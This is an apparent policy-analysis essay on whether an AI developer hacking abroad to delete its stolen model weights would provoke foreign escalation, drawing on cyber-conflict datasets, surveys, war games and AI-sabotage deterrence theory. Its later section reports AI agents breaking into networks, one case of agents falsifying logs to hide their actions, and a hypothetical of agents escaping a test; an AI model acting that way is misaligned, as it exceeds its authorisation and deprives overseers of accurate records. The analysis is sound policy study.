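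Some of the strongest responses have been diplomatic. After Iran launched destructive cyberattacks on Albania, which hosts an Iranian opposition group, the Albanian government considered invoking NATO's mutual defense clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

Valeriano and Maness (2018), in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, complained that exaggerated claims based on a few observations were crowding out more moderate views. The DCID is a good corrective to such claims, but its totals count individual incidents without showing which were responses to earlier ones. US Army Cyber Command also helped expand the dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't entirely remove the resulting bias.

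### Hacking during wars

If cyberattacks provoked violence, the effect should be easiest to see in a war, where both sides already have troops in the field. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared the timing of cyberattacks and physical violence in the conflict in Ukraine that began in 2014, and also used data from Syria's civil war. They found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. This result is more reassuring about hacking during wars than in peacetime, because commanders who are already fighting have other reasons to continue.

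The best-known case of force used in response to hacking occurred in May 2019, when the Israeli military bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. The military said it had already stopped a cyberattack they were attempting. Many commentators called this the first time a state had immediately responded to hacking with bombs.

The strike is weak evidence that hacking provokes war. Militants in Gaza had fired hundreds of rockets at Israel that weekend and Israel was already bombing hundreds of targets, so the hackers' building may have been just another target. By Israel's account the cyberattack had already failed, so the strike wasn't needed to stop it. Hamas is also not a state, and Israel had less to fear from its retaliation than from a major power's. Like the 2015 US drone strike that killed a British hacker for Islamic State in Syria, the Israeli strike shows that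 hackers can become targets once a war is under way.

Hacking could also make a war harder to end. CSIS's *Securing the Digital and Orbital Frontiers in Ukraine*, which analyzes the security of a possible peace in Ukraine, warns that attacks on satellites and computer networks could undermine negotiations even if they didn't restart the fighting outright. This is a forecast, but a count of military responses would miss this kind of harm.

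### A 2026 study that finds more escalation

Researchers who define escalation differently get very different results. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) examined 54 publicly documented hacking campaigns from 2007 to 2025. It classed 48 of them as relevant to conflicts between states and 33 of those, or 69 percent, as escalatory.

Their rule is based on four features of a campaign: its practical impact, whether it is aligned with a state or a state's proxy, whether it is linked to a crisis, and whether it is sustained. Two people coded the campaigns independently. On the 47 cases that both evaluated for escalation, their agreement was 0.948, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

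The coders' high agreement shows that they applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule matches what most people mean by escalation. A campaign can be damaging, sustained and tied to a crisis even if the victim does nothing in return. Arfaoui and colleagues explain that they find more escalation than earlier researchers because those researchers concentrated on military crises and armed conflict. The study also included only well-documented campaigns, which probably favors serious ones. So the 69 percent doesn't contradict the DCID, and it isn't an estimate of the chance that a hack will provoke a harsher response.

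### Why escalation is rare

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan attribute states' restraint to how cyberattacks work. A serious attack takes a long time to prepare, so a leader who wants to retaliate immediately may have nothing ready. The effects are also often limited or hard to predict, so a government that wants to hurt an enemy badly and quickly has better tools.

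Secrecy also helps to prevent escalation. When nobody has publicly claimed an attack, the victim's leaders can investigate, complain privately or say nothing without necessarily looking weak to voters. The Lonergans call this breathing room. Like Jon Lindsay, they also think that officials hesitate to damage a system if they would lose useful access to it.

These arguments fit the large share of DCID incidents that are espionage. They also help explain why the fear that Ben Buchanan describes in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* hasn't produced more open conflict. A state may fear an intruder and still have no quick, effective way to retaliate with a cyber operation.

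AI could weaken the first part of the explanation. If a few people with a capable model can prepare an attack that used to need a skilled team, a leader is more likely to have one ready at short notice. The DCID ends in 2020, well before hackers could use AI in this way, so it can't show whether states would still hold back.

The Lonergans do see one serious danger, because conventional and nuclear weapons increasingly depend on the same digital systems. A spy who breaks into a network to read conventional war plans may find that it also carries nuclear warnings or orders. The state that owns the network could then conclude that the spy was trying to disable its nuclear forces before an attack.

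That worry is old. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the film *WarGames*, about a teenager who hacks into a nuclear command system, led President Ronald Reagan to order the Pentagon's first study of cyber vulnerability. An ordinary commercial data center plays no part in nuclear command, but a developer searching one from abroad might not know which government systems it also hosted.

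### When restraint might fail

Restraint that holds in calm periods may fail in a crisis. Jason Healey, the former White House official who criticized persistent engagement, and Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how states misread each other, made this argument in *The Escalation Inversion* (2020). They first set out the case on each side. Pessimists pointed to attacks that had hit Britain's health service, cut electricity in Ukraine in winter and caused havoc around the world, and asked how long it would be before one killed many people. Optimists replied that no state had answered such an attack with military force.

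Healey and Jervis think cyber operations can provoke escalation at some times and help prevent it at others. When relations are fairly stable, hacking can help prevent escalation by giving a government a way to respond without shooting, as in Cyber Command's 2019 operation against Iran.

In an acute crisis, a government that expects war has an incentive to use its access to enemy networks before the enemy finds and closes it. Its rival knows this and may interpret any new intrusion as the start of an attack. If two states' warships are facing each other across a strait, a hacker discovered in one side's port computers will frighten officials far more than the same hacker would have a year earlier.

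This argument is hard to test because there have been few such crises between major powers since hacking became common. It also seems to fit almost any outcome, since restraint can be read as a sign that relations were stable and escalation as a sign that they weren't. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it matters for hack-back because a developer can't choose when someone steals its weights. Its executives might be planning a search of a foreign data center while diplomats are secretly trying to end a crisis.

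### What surveys of the American public found

Surveys let researchers vary one feature of an attack at a time, which they can't do with historical cases. In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks to learn whether people respond to the damage or to the weapon. According to *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), people were less willing to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects. Kreps and Schneider concluded that the public sees a "firebreak" between hacking and physical force, which helps to stop a conflict from spreading from one to the other.

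Hedgecock and Sukin offer a different explanation. Their own survey varied whether the attack was cyber or physical, how much damage it did, when the victim identified the attacker, and how certain the identification was. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. Covertness, meaning slow or uncertain attribution, had the largest effect, reducing support for retaliation against both cyber and physical attacks. People may therefore be more forgiving of hacking because they expect it to be secret. If so, they would be less forgiving when the victim identifies the hacker quickly and confidently.

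A third survey found that damage does matter. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave in which Americans wanted harsher retaliation as the harm grew, though not linearly. Deaths led to the most drastic choices, but billions of dollars in economic damage also led people to support severe retaliation. Respondents were more willing to retaliate against a state or a terrorist organization than against unaffiliated individuals.

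The political relationship between states also affects how people respond to doubt about who carried out an attack. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,025 Americans, who were less willing to support retaliation when attribution was less certain. The size of this effect depended on the suspected attacker, and allies benefited from existing goodwill. This fits the example of Australian and Chinese officials, who would start with different suspicions about the same American intruder.

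These surveys differ on how much damage matters but agree that attribution and identity do. But they measure what Americans want their government to do, not what governments do. Public opinion presumably limits American leaders more than Chinese leaders, who control much of what their public learns about an attack.

### War games

In a war game, several players decide together as a crisis unfolds, which is closer to how governments work. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a game in which the players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch offensive cyber operations.

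The researchers then put the question to 800 people recruited through Amazon's online job marketplace. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred an escalatory offensive response. That last group could matter if its members held posts that let them influence a state's response.

Benjamin Jensen and Valeriano, who both work on the DCID, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. They gave participants a military crisis and a wide range of possible responses. Participants who used cyber options did so more often to calm the crisis than to intensify it. Hacking gave them an option stronger than a protest and weaker than an airstrike.

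*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested the danger that the Lonergans see in nuclear systems, using a game with 580 players in 115 groups. The games were held at universities, military colleges and a US weapons laboratory, in several countries and online. Thirty groups had a secret way to attack the rival's nuclear command system and also learned that their own was vulnerable. Another 27 had only the secret means of attack, 29 knew only of their own vulnerability, and 29 had neither.

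In the first scenario, 39 of the 115 groups put nuclear forces on alert. But Schneider and colleagues found that fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to strike first. The greater danger came from players who trusted their own cyber weapons too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. A developer could make a milder version of the same mistake by being too sure that its tool would delete only one file.

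### An experiment with future army officers

The most detailed recent experiment, Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), found more willingness to escalate. It surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor. The cadets then chose a response and a target, with options ranging from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

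A response counted as escalation if it crossed from cyber to physical means, or from a group to the state behind it.

| Attack the cadets read about | Cadets who chose to escalate |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40.7% |
| Armed attack | 5.0% |
| By the Iranian army | 13.5% |
| By insurgents | 27.5% |

The gap between 40.7 and 5 percent is partly due to the scoring. An armed attack by the Iranian army is already at the top of the scale, so no available response could count as escalation, while a cyberattack is far enough below the top that a stronger response could.

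Sukin and Hedgecock checked whether scoring alone could explain the difference by calculating what random choices would produce. When sponsored insurgents carried out the attack, random choices would have produced escalation 43 percent of the time after a cyberattack and 29 percent after an armed one, a gap of 14 points. The actual figures were 54 and 9 percent, a gap of 45 points, which is more than scoring alone can explain.

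But the cadets who escalated mostly did so cautiously. The use of cyber means reduced the share who chose the most extreme response, an armed attack on a state, by about 8 percentage points. The attacker's identity mattered more. An armed attack on Iran was the choice of 27 percent of cadets when the Iranian army was responsible, but only 7 percent when insurgents sponsored by Iran were. Yet 71 percent of the cadets in the insurgent group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong.

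Many cadets explained their choices in terms of proportionality and deterrence. One thought that attacking Iran directly would have "much broader consequences" than hitting the insurgents. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less severe.

This seems to conflict with their 2023 survey, in which covertness reduced support for retaliation, but the two studies measured different things. The 2023 survey measured how far the public supported retaliation when it was unclear who had attacked. The 2026 study measured whether a response was more severe than the attack, and the cadets usually knew who had carried it out. Someone can prefer a mild response and still choose one more severe than the attack. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians.

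### Where the experiments and the record disagree

Both kinds of evidence suggest that people seldom respond to hacking with a major military attack, and that many prefer to use similar means against the group that attacked them. However, about a third of the cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, whereas governments have almost never done so.

The fictional attack was probably much worse than a typical real one. It caused 12 casualties, while most of the incidents in the DCID involved stolen information. If the cadets had read about stolen information instead, presumably far fewer would have called for an armed response. The disagreement may therefore be about how people would respond to a kind of attack that has rarely happened.

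The cadets also faced no consequences for their choices, whereas a president who orders an airstrike risks soldiers' lives, an election and a wider war. The survey ended after one decision, so it included no Iranian response. On the other hand, the cadets felt none of the anger or public pressure that follows a real attack and might push a president toward force. Nobody knows whether this difference matters more than the lack of consequences.

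Several of these studies share researchers, so they are less independent than they first appear. Kathryn Hedgecock co-wrote both the West Point study and the 2023 article on the DCID, and Jensen and Valeriano have worked on both war games and the dataset. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't suggest that anyone is biased.

### How much can the historical record rule out?

The public record omits operations that stayed secret, which could make states look more or less restrained than they are. Suppose one state wipes another's servers and the victim secretly does the same in return. If only the first attack becomes public, the victim will seem to have held back. But leaders who want to avoid a quarrel have good reason to keep quiet about an intrusion, so many cases of restraint are probably missing too.

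Even a complete record would leave some uncertainty. Suppose that none of the DCID's 433 incidents led to a military response. If the true chance of such a response were *p* for each incident, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)⁴³³, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.7 percent. A record with no military responses would therefore still be fairly consistent with a true rate of one in every 145 incidents.

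The comparison is even weaker for a developer that wants to delete its stolen weights, because most of the incidents are spying and only about 46 involve degradation, the type closest to deleting files. Even if none of those 46 led to a military response, the true chance of one could be as high as 6.3 percent. The real risk is probably much lower, but 46 cases are too few to establish that, and the calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and similar to one another.

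States may also have shown restraint because the stakes were low. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that states usually choose deniable operations for disputes that aren't worth a war. If so, past restraint doesn't show that hacking itself is safe, because the disputes mattered little to the governments involved. A leading AI model might matter a great deal to the state that had acquired it.

### Does anyone record companies as attackers?

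Researchers could study private hack-back directly if their datasets identified companies that hack. EuRepoC (2023), the codebook of the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, comes closest to doing this. It has a category for private technology companies, but the category also includes research bodies and hackers for hire without state ties, so counting its entries would not give the number of hack-backs. Version 1.3 of EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024.

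The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database begins in 2014. The *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists five types of attacker, none of which is a company. The table shows how each dataset would probably treat a developer that broke into a foreign network to find its weights.

| Dataset | Attackers it covers | Likely treatment of the developer |
|---|---|---|
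| DCID | States, with a marker for third parties that start an incident | Left out, unless public reports blamed the US government |
| EuRepoC | States, groups linked to them, other groups and individuals | Placed with hackers for hire and research bodies |
| Cyber Events Database | States, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and hobbyists | No suitable category |

Under the DCID's rule, if a developer hacked a Chinese company and everyone publicly blamed the NSA, the incident could enter the dataset as an American state operation. Some private hack-backs may already be misattributed in the record. Harry and colleagues take attributions from their sources without checking them independently, so a news report's mistake would carry over into their data too.

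A limited search found no survey or war game in which the attacker was a company. The unaffiliated individuals in Leal and Musgrave's experiment are the closest substitute, but they don't have offices, customers or Pentagon contracts. None of the experiments described here used an AI agent as the attacker. Sukin and Hedgecock note that some scholars fear states will use AI to shift blame for their attacks.

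### What carries over to private hack-back?

The evidence is most useful for judging the milder steps of active defense. A developer that searches a staging server or a rival's network is doing roughly what spies do, and states have usually tolerated spying. If officials in the rival state reacted as governments usually have, they would complain, tighten their security and perhaps retaliate in kind, but war would be very unlikely.

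The record is weaker evidence that deleting the weights would not cause escalation. Two of the Lonergans' reasons for restraint would also be weaker, because the developer would have little further use for its access and the rival company would soon notice that its most valuable file was gone. The rival might value the loss at billions of dollars, and Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that a loss that large can make people want severe retaliation even when nobody has died.

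Governments also restrain themselves in ways that a company can't copy. Officials can cancel an operation because a summit is coming or because a rival has privately offered to talk. A developer's executives wouldn't know about the offer. By hacking back, they would also risk harming the whole country.

The West Point cadets mostly wanted to punish the group that carried out an attack and spare its sponsor, even when they believed the two had strong ties. If foreign officials thought the same way, they would be more likely to go after the developer's servers, offices and employees than the US government. That might limit escalation between the two states, but foreign police might still arrest the developer's engineers.

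Foreign officials may not respond as American cadets do, though. The surveys asked Americans how their own country should respond, and the players who represented Beijing in a war game were not the people who make decisions there. A Chinese official might distinguish less between an American company and its government than a cadet does between Iran and its insurgents. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the same intrusion to retired officials in several countries, varying whether the intruder was an intelligence agency, a contractor or a company acting alone, and asking the officials what their own government should do.

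## How would a foreign state read an AI developer's pursuit of its stolen weights?

Officials in a rival state would probably see a developer's search of an important network as American spying, and the deletion of files there as American sabotage. They would most likely respond with protests, criminal charges, pressure on the company or hacking of their own. Force is unlikely at any stage. Nobody has publicly reported a hack-back of this kind, so most of these judgments are inferred from only partly similar cases.

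### The five steps from the other side

In the theft described earlier, intruders copied a one-trillion-parameter model to a small business's server in a neutral country, and the copy ended up at an AI company in a rival state. The table shows what foreign officials could notice as the developer responded.

| Step | What officials could see | Explanation other than a US operation | Likely response | Basis |
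|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoys and tracing at home | Nothing, unless the thieves realize they took a fake | None needed | None | Inference, but nearly certain |
| 2. Beacon in a stolen file | A machine contacting an unfamiliar address | Ordinary software checking for updates | Remove the file and say nothing | Inference |
| 3. Entering the staging server | A stranger's login at a small business | A criminal, or a technician the owner hired | Police inquiry in the neutral country | Inference, with one partial precedent |
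| 4. Searching the rival company's network | Stolen passwords, a wide search, little copying | A commercial spy, a ransomware gang or an escaped AI agent | Protest, charges, sanctions on the developer, counter-intrusion | Evidence about states, inference about companies |
| 5. Deleting or corrupting the copies | Missing or damaged files | Disk failure, a careless employee or an extortionist | As for step 4, perhaps with damage in return | Mostly inference |

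A foreign state would find it awkward to complain about a beacon, because its officials would have to explain how an American company's document came to be on a computer in their country. The same embarrassment might keep them from complaining about a search or a deletion, although they could accuse an American of breaking in without mentioning what he was looking for.

At step 3, the neutral country has more reason to react than the rival state, because the server is on its territory. The rival's officials may learn of the entry only if the thieves are still watching the server, in which case the thieves would also know that the developer was following them. Google's reported entry into a computer in Taiwan is a partial precedent. It led to no known prosecution or protest, but it is only one case, and the owner may have given permission.

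There is more evidence about searches like step 4 because states constantly spy on each other. China's accusation that the NSA broke into its National Time Service Center came more than three and a half years after the date China gives for the start of the operation. A developer's executives might likewise hear nothing for years while foreign hackers searched the developer's network to find out who had ordered the intrusion.

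A company is also easier to punish than an intelligence agency such as the NSA, which has no sales in China to lose. China can ban a developer's products, pressure its suppliers and arrest an engineer who travels through Shanghai. Prosecution and sanctions are therefore more plausible than after ordinary state spying, though no known case confirms this.

Deletion is harder to explain away, because the logs would probably show that someone had given the command. Corrupting the weights could be worse. If the team altered some of them and nobody noticed, the company might keep supplying the model to a hospital or an army. Officials who later traced deaths to the altered model would be under much more pressure to retaliate than if they had only lost a file. Even then, governments' record of restraint suggests that they would use force only if they thought the damage was part of a larger attack,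 as they might during a military crisis.

### Who holds the weights, and did Washington agree?

The rival state's reaction would also depend on whose computers the developer had entered. All the judgments in this table are inferences.

| Holder of the weights | Without Washington's approval | With Washington's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Little reaction, or a complaint about trespass | Protest to Washington |
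| Contractor that also serves the state | Suspicion of American counterintelligence, quiet retaliation | The same, but directed more at the US government |
| State laboratory | Treated as a US attack unless Washington can show otherwise | Treated as a US attack, correctly |

A state loses little when someone deletes a gang's files, and may even be pleased, but it may still object to Americans policing its territory. The contractor is a more delicate target because the team would have to search its other files to find the weights, and those might include documents it had stolen for its country's security ministry. The ministry would probably worry more about those documents than about the model. At a state laboratory, the team would be destroying files that the government regards as its own.

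The AI company in the example falls between the contractor and the laboratory. It may be privately owned, but officials would react more strongly if the army or a ministry relied on its models.

US government approval would make little difference to foreign officials' first impression, because they would expect a denial either way. It would matter more over the following days, because a government that had approved the operation would know what the developer's team had done and could call it off. Otherwise, the US government might first hear of the operation from the foreign government.

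Washington could most convincingly show that it was not involved by prosecuting the developer. Governments rarely prosecute people for following their orders, so charges would be much better evidence than a denial. But prosecutors seem never to have charged a company with hacking back, and might not want to start with the victim of a major theft. Foreign officials could then interpret the lack of charges as approval, although tolerating a hack does not make a state legally responsible for it.

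### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival officials may see a leading model as a source of national power, regardless of who trained it. American officials already talk this way. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If officials in Beijing think the same way, they could see the deletion of a model as sabotage of a national program.

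In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang explain why they expect states to threaten each other with this kind of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

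The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to overpower every rival, and they couldn't trust it if it promised not to. But rivals could disrupt the project before it succeeded, because it would need enormous data centers that are hard to hide. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. A state that expected this would have good reason not to try to build superintelligence alone.

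In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the theory, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say sabotage would clearly be justified against, for example, a huge fleet of AIs that designs the next generation of AI with full autonomy.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that AI improves gradually, with no equivalent of a missile launch, so a state may not know which advance should trigger an attack, and its rivals may not know either. The sabotage might also fail, and the threat of it may not be believable because the attacker would risk a severe response. The paper points out that in 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack.

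In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on how little states can see of each other's progress. A state with poor intelligence might attack too early or miss a sudden advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say it would do so in any race for superintelligence, whether or not states threatened sabotage.

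Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic problem. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged. If so, the state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer the state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. That is a reason to expect some delay, but not to expect the state to give up its project.

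*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that making AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage could itself be dangerous, because rivals would then have only ballistic attacks left to threaten.

States have sabotaged programs they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea, which built nuclear weapons anyway. These were actual attacks, so they offer little evidence about whether a threat alone would have worked.

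### What the theory implies for hack-back

MAIM is doubtful as a prediction, but it helps show how a security official might interpret a developer's deletion of its stolen weights. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argues that even stealing weights could count as a MAIM attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, a developer that deleted the weights would be answering one act of sabotage with another, and would be destroying data when the thieves had only copied it.

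The theory fits this case imperfectly, because it concerns projects that might soon produce superintelligence, while the developer would only be deleting a copy of an existing model. The deletion might badly set back a laboratory that was using the stolen model to automate its research, but not one that was only using it in a chatbot. But the laboratory's government might not know that the developer's team was after only that one file.

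A foreign state could also mistake a private deletion for an official warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage delays a project whoever carries it out. But they also suggest that when other communication fails, an early escalation can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival knows who is sending the message. If a developer wiped a model from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might wrongly take it as a warning from Washington and respond.

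Other writers prefer to make states less afraid of losing the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. Neither approach would recover stolen weights, but a government that thought it could cope with a rival having the model would have less reason to approve a risky attempt to delete the rival's copy.

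### If AI agents carried out the pursuit

A frontier developer would have an obvious reason to use its own AI agents, since they might find the weights before the thief could hide more copies. A recent intrusion gives some idea of how fast they could be. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwanese government networks in early July 2026 that the Israeli firm Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned toward the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

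It is unclear whether people chose those last targets. An agent looking for stolen weights could reach similar ones by accident, for example by using a password that works at both an AI company and a power company in the same data center. The owner would then find an intruder in critical infrastructure, which is one of the best signs that someone is preparing an attack.

Human supervision would slow the agents a lot. If eight agents each asked to enter a new machine every two minutes, they would make 240 requests an hour, but a supervisor who spent five minutes on each could check only 12. The developer would need 20 supervisors or would have to slow the agents to a twentieth of their speed, though it might instead let them continue unchecked.

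Agents could also destroy the complete and accurate logs that a developer would need to prove it had looked for only one file. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal what they were doing by falsifying logs. If a developer's agents did the same, even the developer might not know what they had touched.

Identifying the model might not help foreign investigators much either. Lee reports that Dream could not determine which model the attackers in Taiwan had used. Even if investigators recognized an OpenAI model, the operator could be OpenAI, the Pentagon or a criminal with an account.

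On the other hand, a claim that an intrusion was an accident is more believable if an AI agent carried it out. Martin reports that in September 2026 China's internet regulator released a governance framework that lists "loss of control" as a core risk, so Chinese officials take the possibility seriously. But an agent that searched methodically for one company's weights would not look like an accident, and Beijing would have reason to suspect that the claim was an excuse.

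Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed not to launch major military operations without human involvement. A company's search for its stolen weights is not a military operation, so the agreement would not cover it. But if Chinese officials thought the Pentagon was running the agents conducting the search, they could question whether Washington intended to honor the agreement.

### Would the pursuit work?

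Suppose the rival company has five copies of the weights, and the team has an 80 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. On average one copy would survive.

| Number of copies | All deleted, at 80% for each | All deleted, at 95% for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
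| 10 | 11% | 60% |

The team would need a success rate of about 98 percent for each copy to have a 90 percent chance of removing all five. Removing only four achieves almost nothing, because the company can quickly replace them from the remaining copy. Copying a terabyte over a 100-gigabit link inside a data center takes 80 seconds if the disks can keep up.

In practice, the chances of finding each copy are linked. If all five are in one storage system under one administrator's password, the team may find either all of them or none, and its chance of complete success is closer to 80 percent. If one is on a disconnected drive in a safe, the chance is almost zero. A careless gang is more likely to keep every copy in one system, and a state laboratory is more likely to keep one offline. Hack-back is therefore least likely to work against a state laboratory, where the reaction would be most dangerous,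 and most likely to work against a gang that hasn't yet sold the weights, when a foreign state would have the least reason to object.

The team also has to avoid discovery. Suppose each deletion attempt has a 20 percent chance of being noticed, independently of whether it succeeds. The chance of deleting all five copies unnoticed is then 0.33 × 0.33, or about 11 percent. The chance that someone notices and at least one copy survives is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45 percent, which makes the worst outcome about four times as likely as the best. These numbers are invented, and a skilled team might do much better, but it would need to be very good at both deleting copies and avoiding notice.

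Even a successful team couldn't be sure it had found every copy, since one might remain somewhere it hadn't looked. The rival could also rebuild some of the lost capability by distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the models that US agencies say Chinese companies have targeted this way.

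### What the alternatives could recover

A developer has several lawful options, but none would reliably restore its exclusive possession of the model. The table is mostly inference because no publicly known theft of frontier weights has tested these measures.

| Measure | What it could achieve | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Waste the thief's time and reveal the theft sooner | Help after the thief has taken the real file |
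| Fingerprints in the model | Show that a rival is using the stolen weights | Delete them, or show who ordered the theft |
| Referral to the FBI | Obtain logs abroad and perhaps identify the thief | Lawfully search a data center in a rival state that refuses consent |
| Request to a cloud provider | Preserve evidence and suspend an account | Force the provider to act |
| Court order | Compel a provider within the court's reach to remove a copy | Reach a company that uses its own servers in a rival state |
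| Sanctions and chip controls | Make every copy less useful | Remove any copy |
| US-China incident channel | Reduce the risk of a misunderstanding | Recover weights |

This kind of fingerprint is a set of odd answers that the developer trains the model to give to a few secret questions, not the string of characters that identifies a file. If the developer later suspects that a rival's chatbot runs on the stolen weights, it can ask the chatbot those questions like any other user. An unrelated model might give each odd answer by chance one time in a hundred. If there are five questions and they are independent, the chance that it gives all five odd answers is one in ten billion. A match on all five would be strong evidence, and the developer could collect it without breaking into anything.

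A fingerprint might not expose stolen weights, because the thief could train it out of the model or keep the model for internal use, where outsiders can't query it. The developer would also have to make sure that a model trained on its public answers could not have picked up the same responses. Otherwise, the developer might mistake distillation for theft.

The developer could refer the theft to the FBI, which has powers the developer lacks, such as asking foreign police to preserve the staging server's logs. The developer would lose control over the timing and perhaps the publicity, but it wouldn't be breaking the law.

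Cloud providers are the best hope of removing copies. If the thief had stored the weights with an American provider, the provider could preserve the evidence and close the account without anyone hacking a computer, even if the data center were abroad. The provider might refuse to act on a request alone, since a dishonest developer could accuse a competitor to shut down its service. A court order would deal with that problem.

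A court may still act too late. A judge can act within days in an emergency, but someone must first find the right account or domain. Lee notes that QTFY, the Chinese hacking group whose domains the US seized in August 2026, had been operating since May 2018. The seizure shut down its platforms but did not recover anything the group had stolen.

Sanctions can punish the company that bought the weights, and chip controls can limit how much it gains from them. A large model needs many advanced chips to serve millions of users. The controls would affect every copy, including one on a disconnected drive that no search would find. Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. However, a rival that already has enough chips could still run the model. Beijing has also repeatedly threatened to retaliate against US restrictions,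 so chip controls carry a risk of escalation too, though officials would be choosing openly to take it.

### The US-China incident channel

The White House and Beijing announced in September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which agree on the plan for the channel, though the American text refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese text to "AI incidents".

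On November 10, Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

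Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's later remarks doesn't mention the channel. A limited search found no evidence that the channel was working by late November.

It is also unclear whether the channel would cover hack-back. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Using agents to pursue stolen weights would fit that description. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which might include deleting the weights but probably not searching for them. The channel might not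 cover a pursuit by human engineers who used no AI, or the original theft.

Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and enter a data center in Shanghai. The developer tells Washington, which alerts Beijing and passes on the addresses the agents are using. Chinese technicians can then block the agents and check Washington's account against what they see. Without the alert, they might spend the first hours preparing for an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of mistake and argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

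The channel would work less well for a deliberate hack-back. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a system that required major AI companies to report serious incidents. A developer might promptly report agents that had escaped, but reporting agents it had sent deliberately would mean confessing to a crime. To get any protection from the channel, the developer would have to tell the US government before the agents left its own network. The government would then have to stop the operation or be ready to answer for it.
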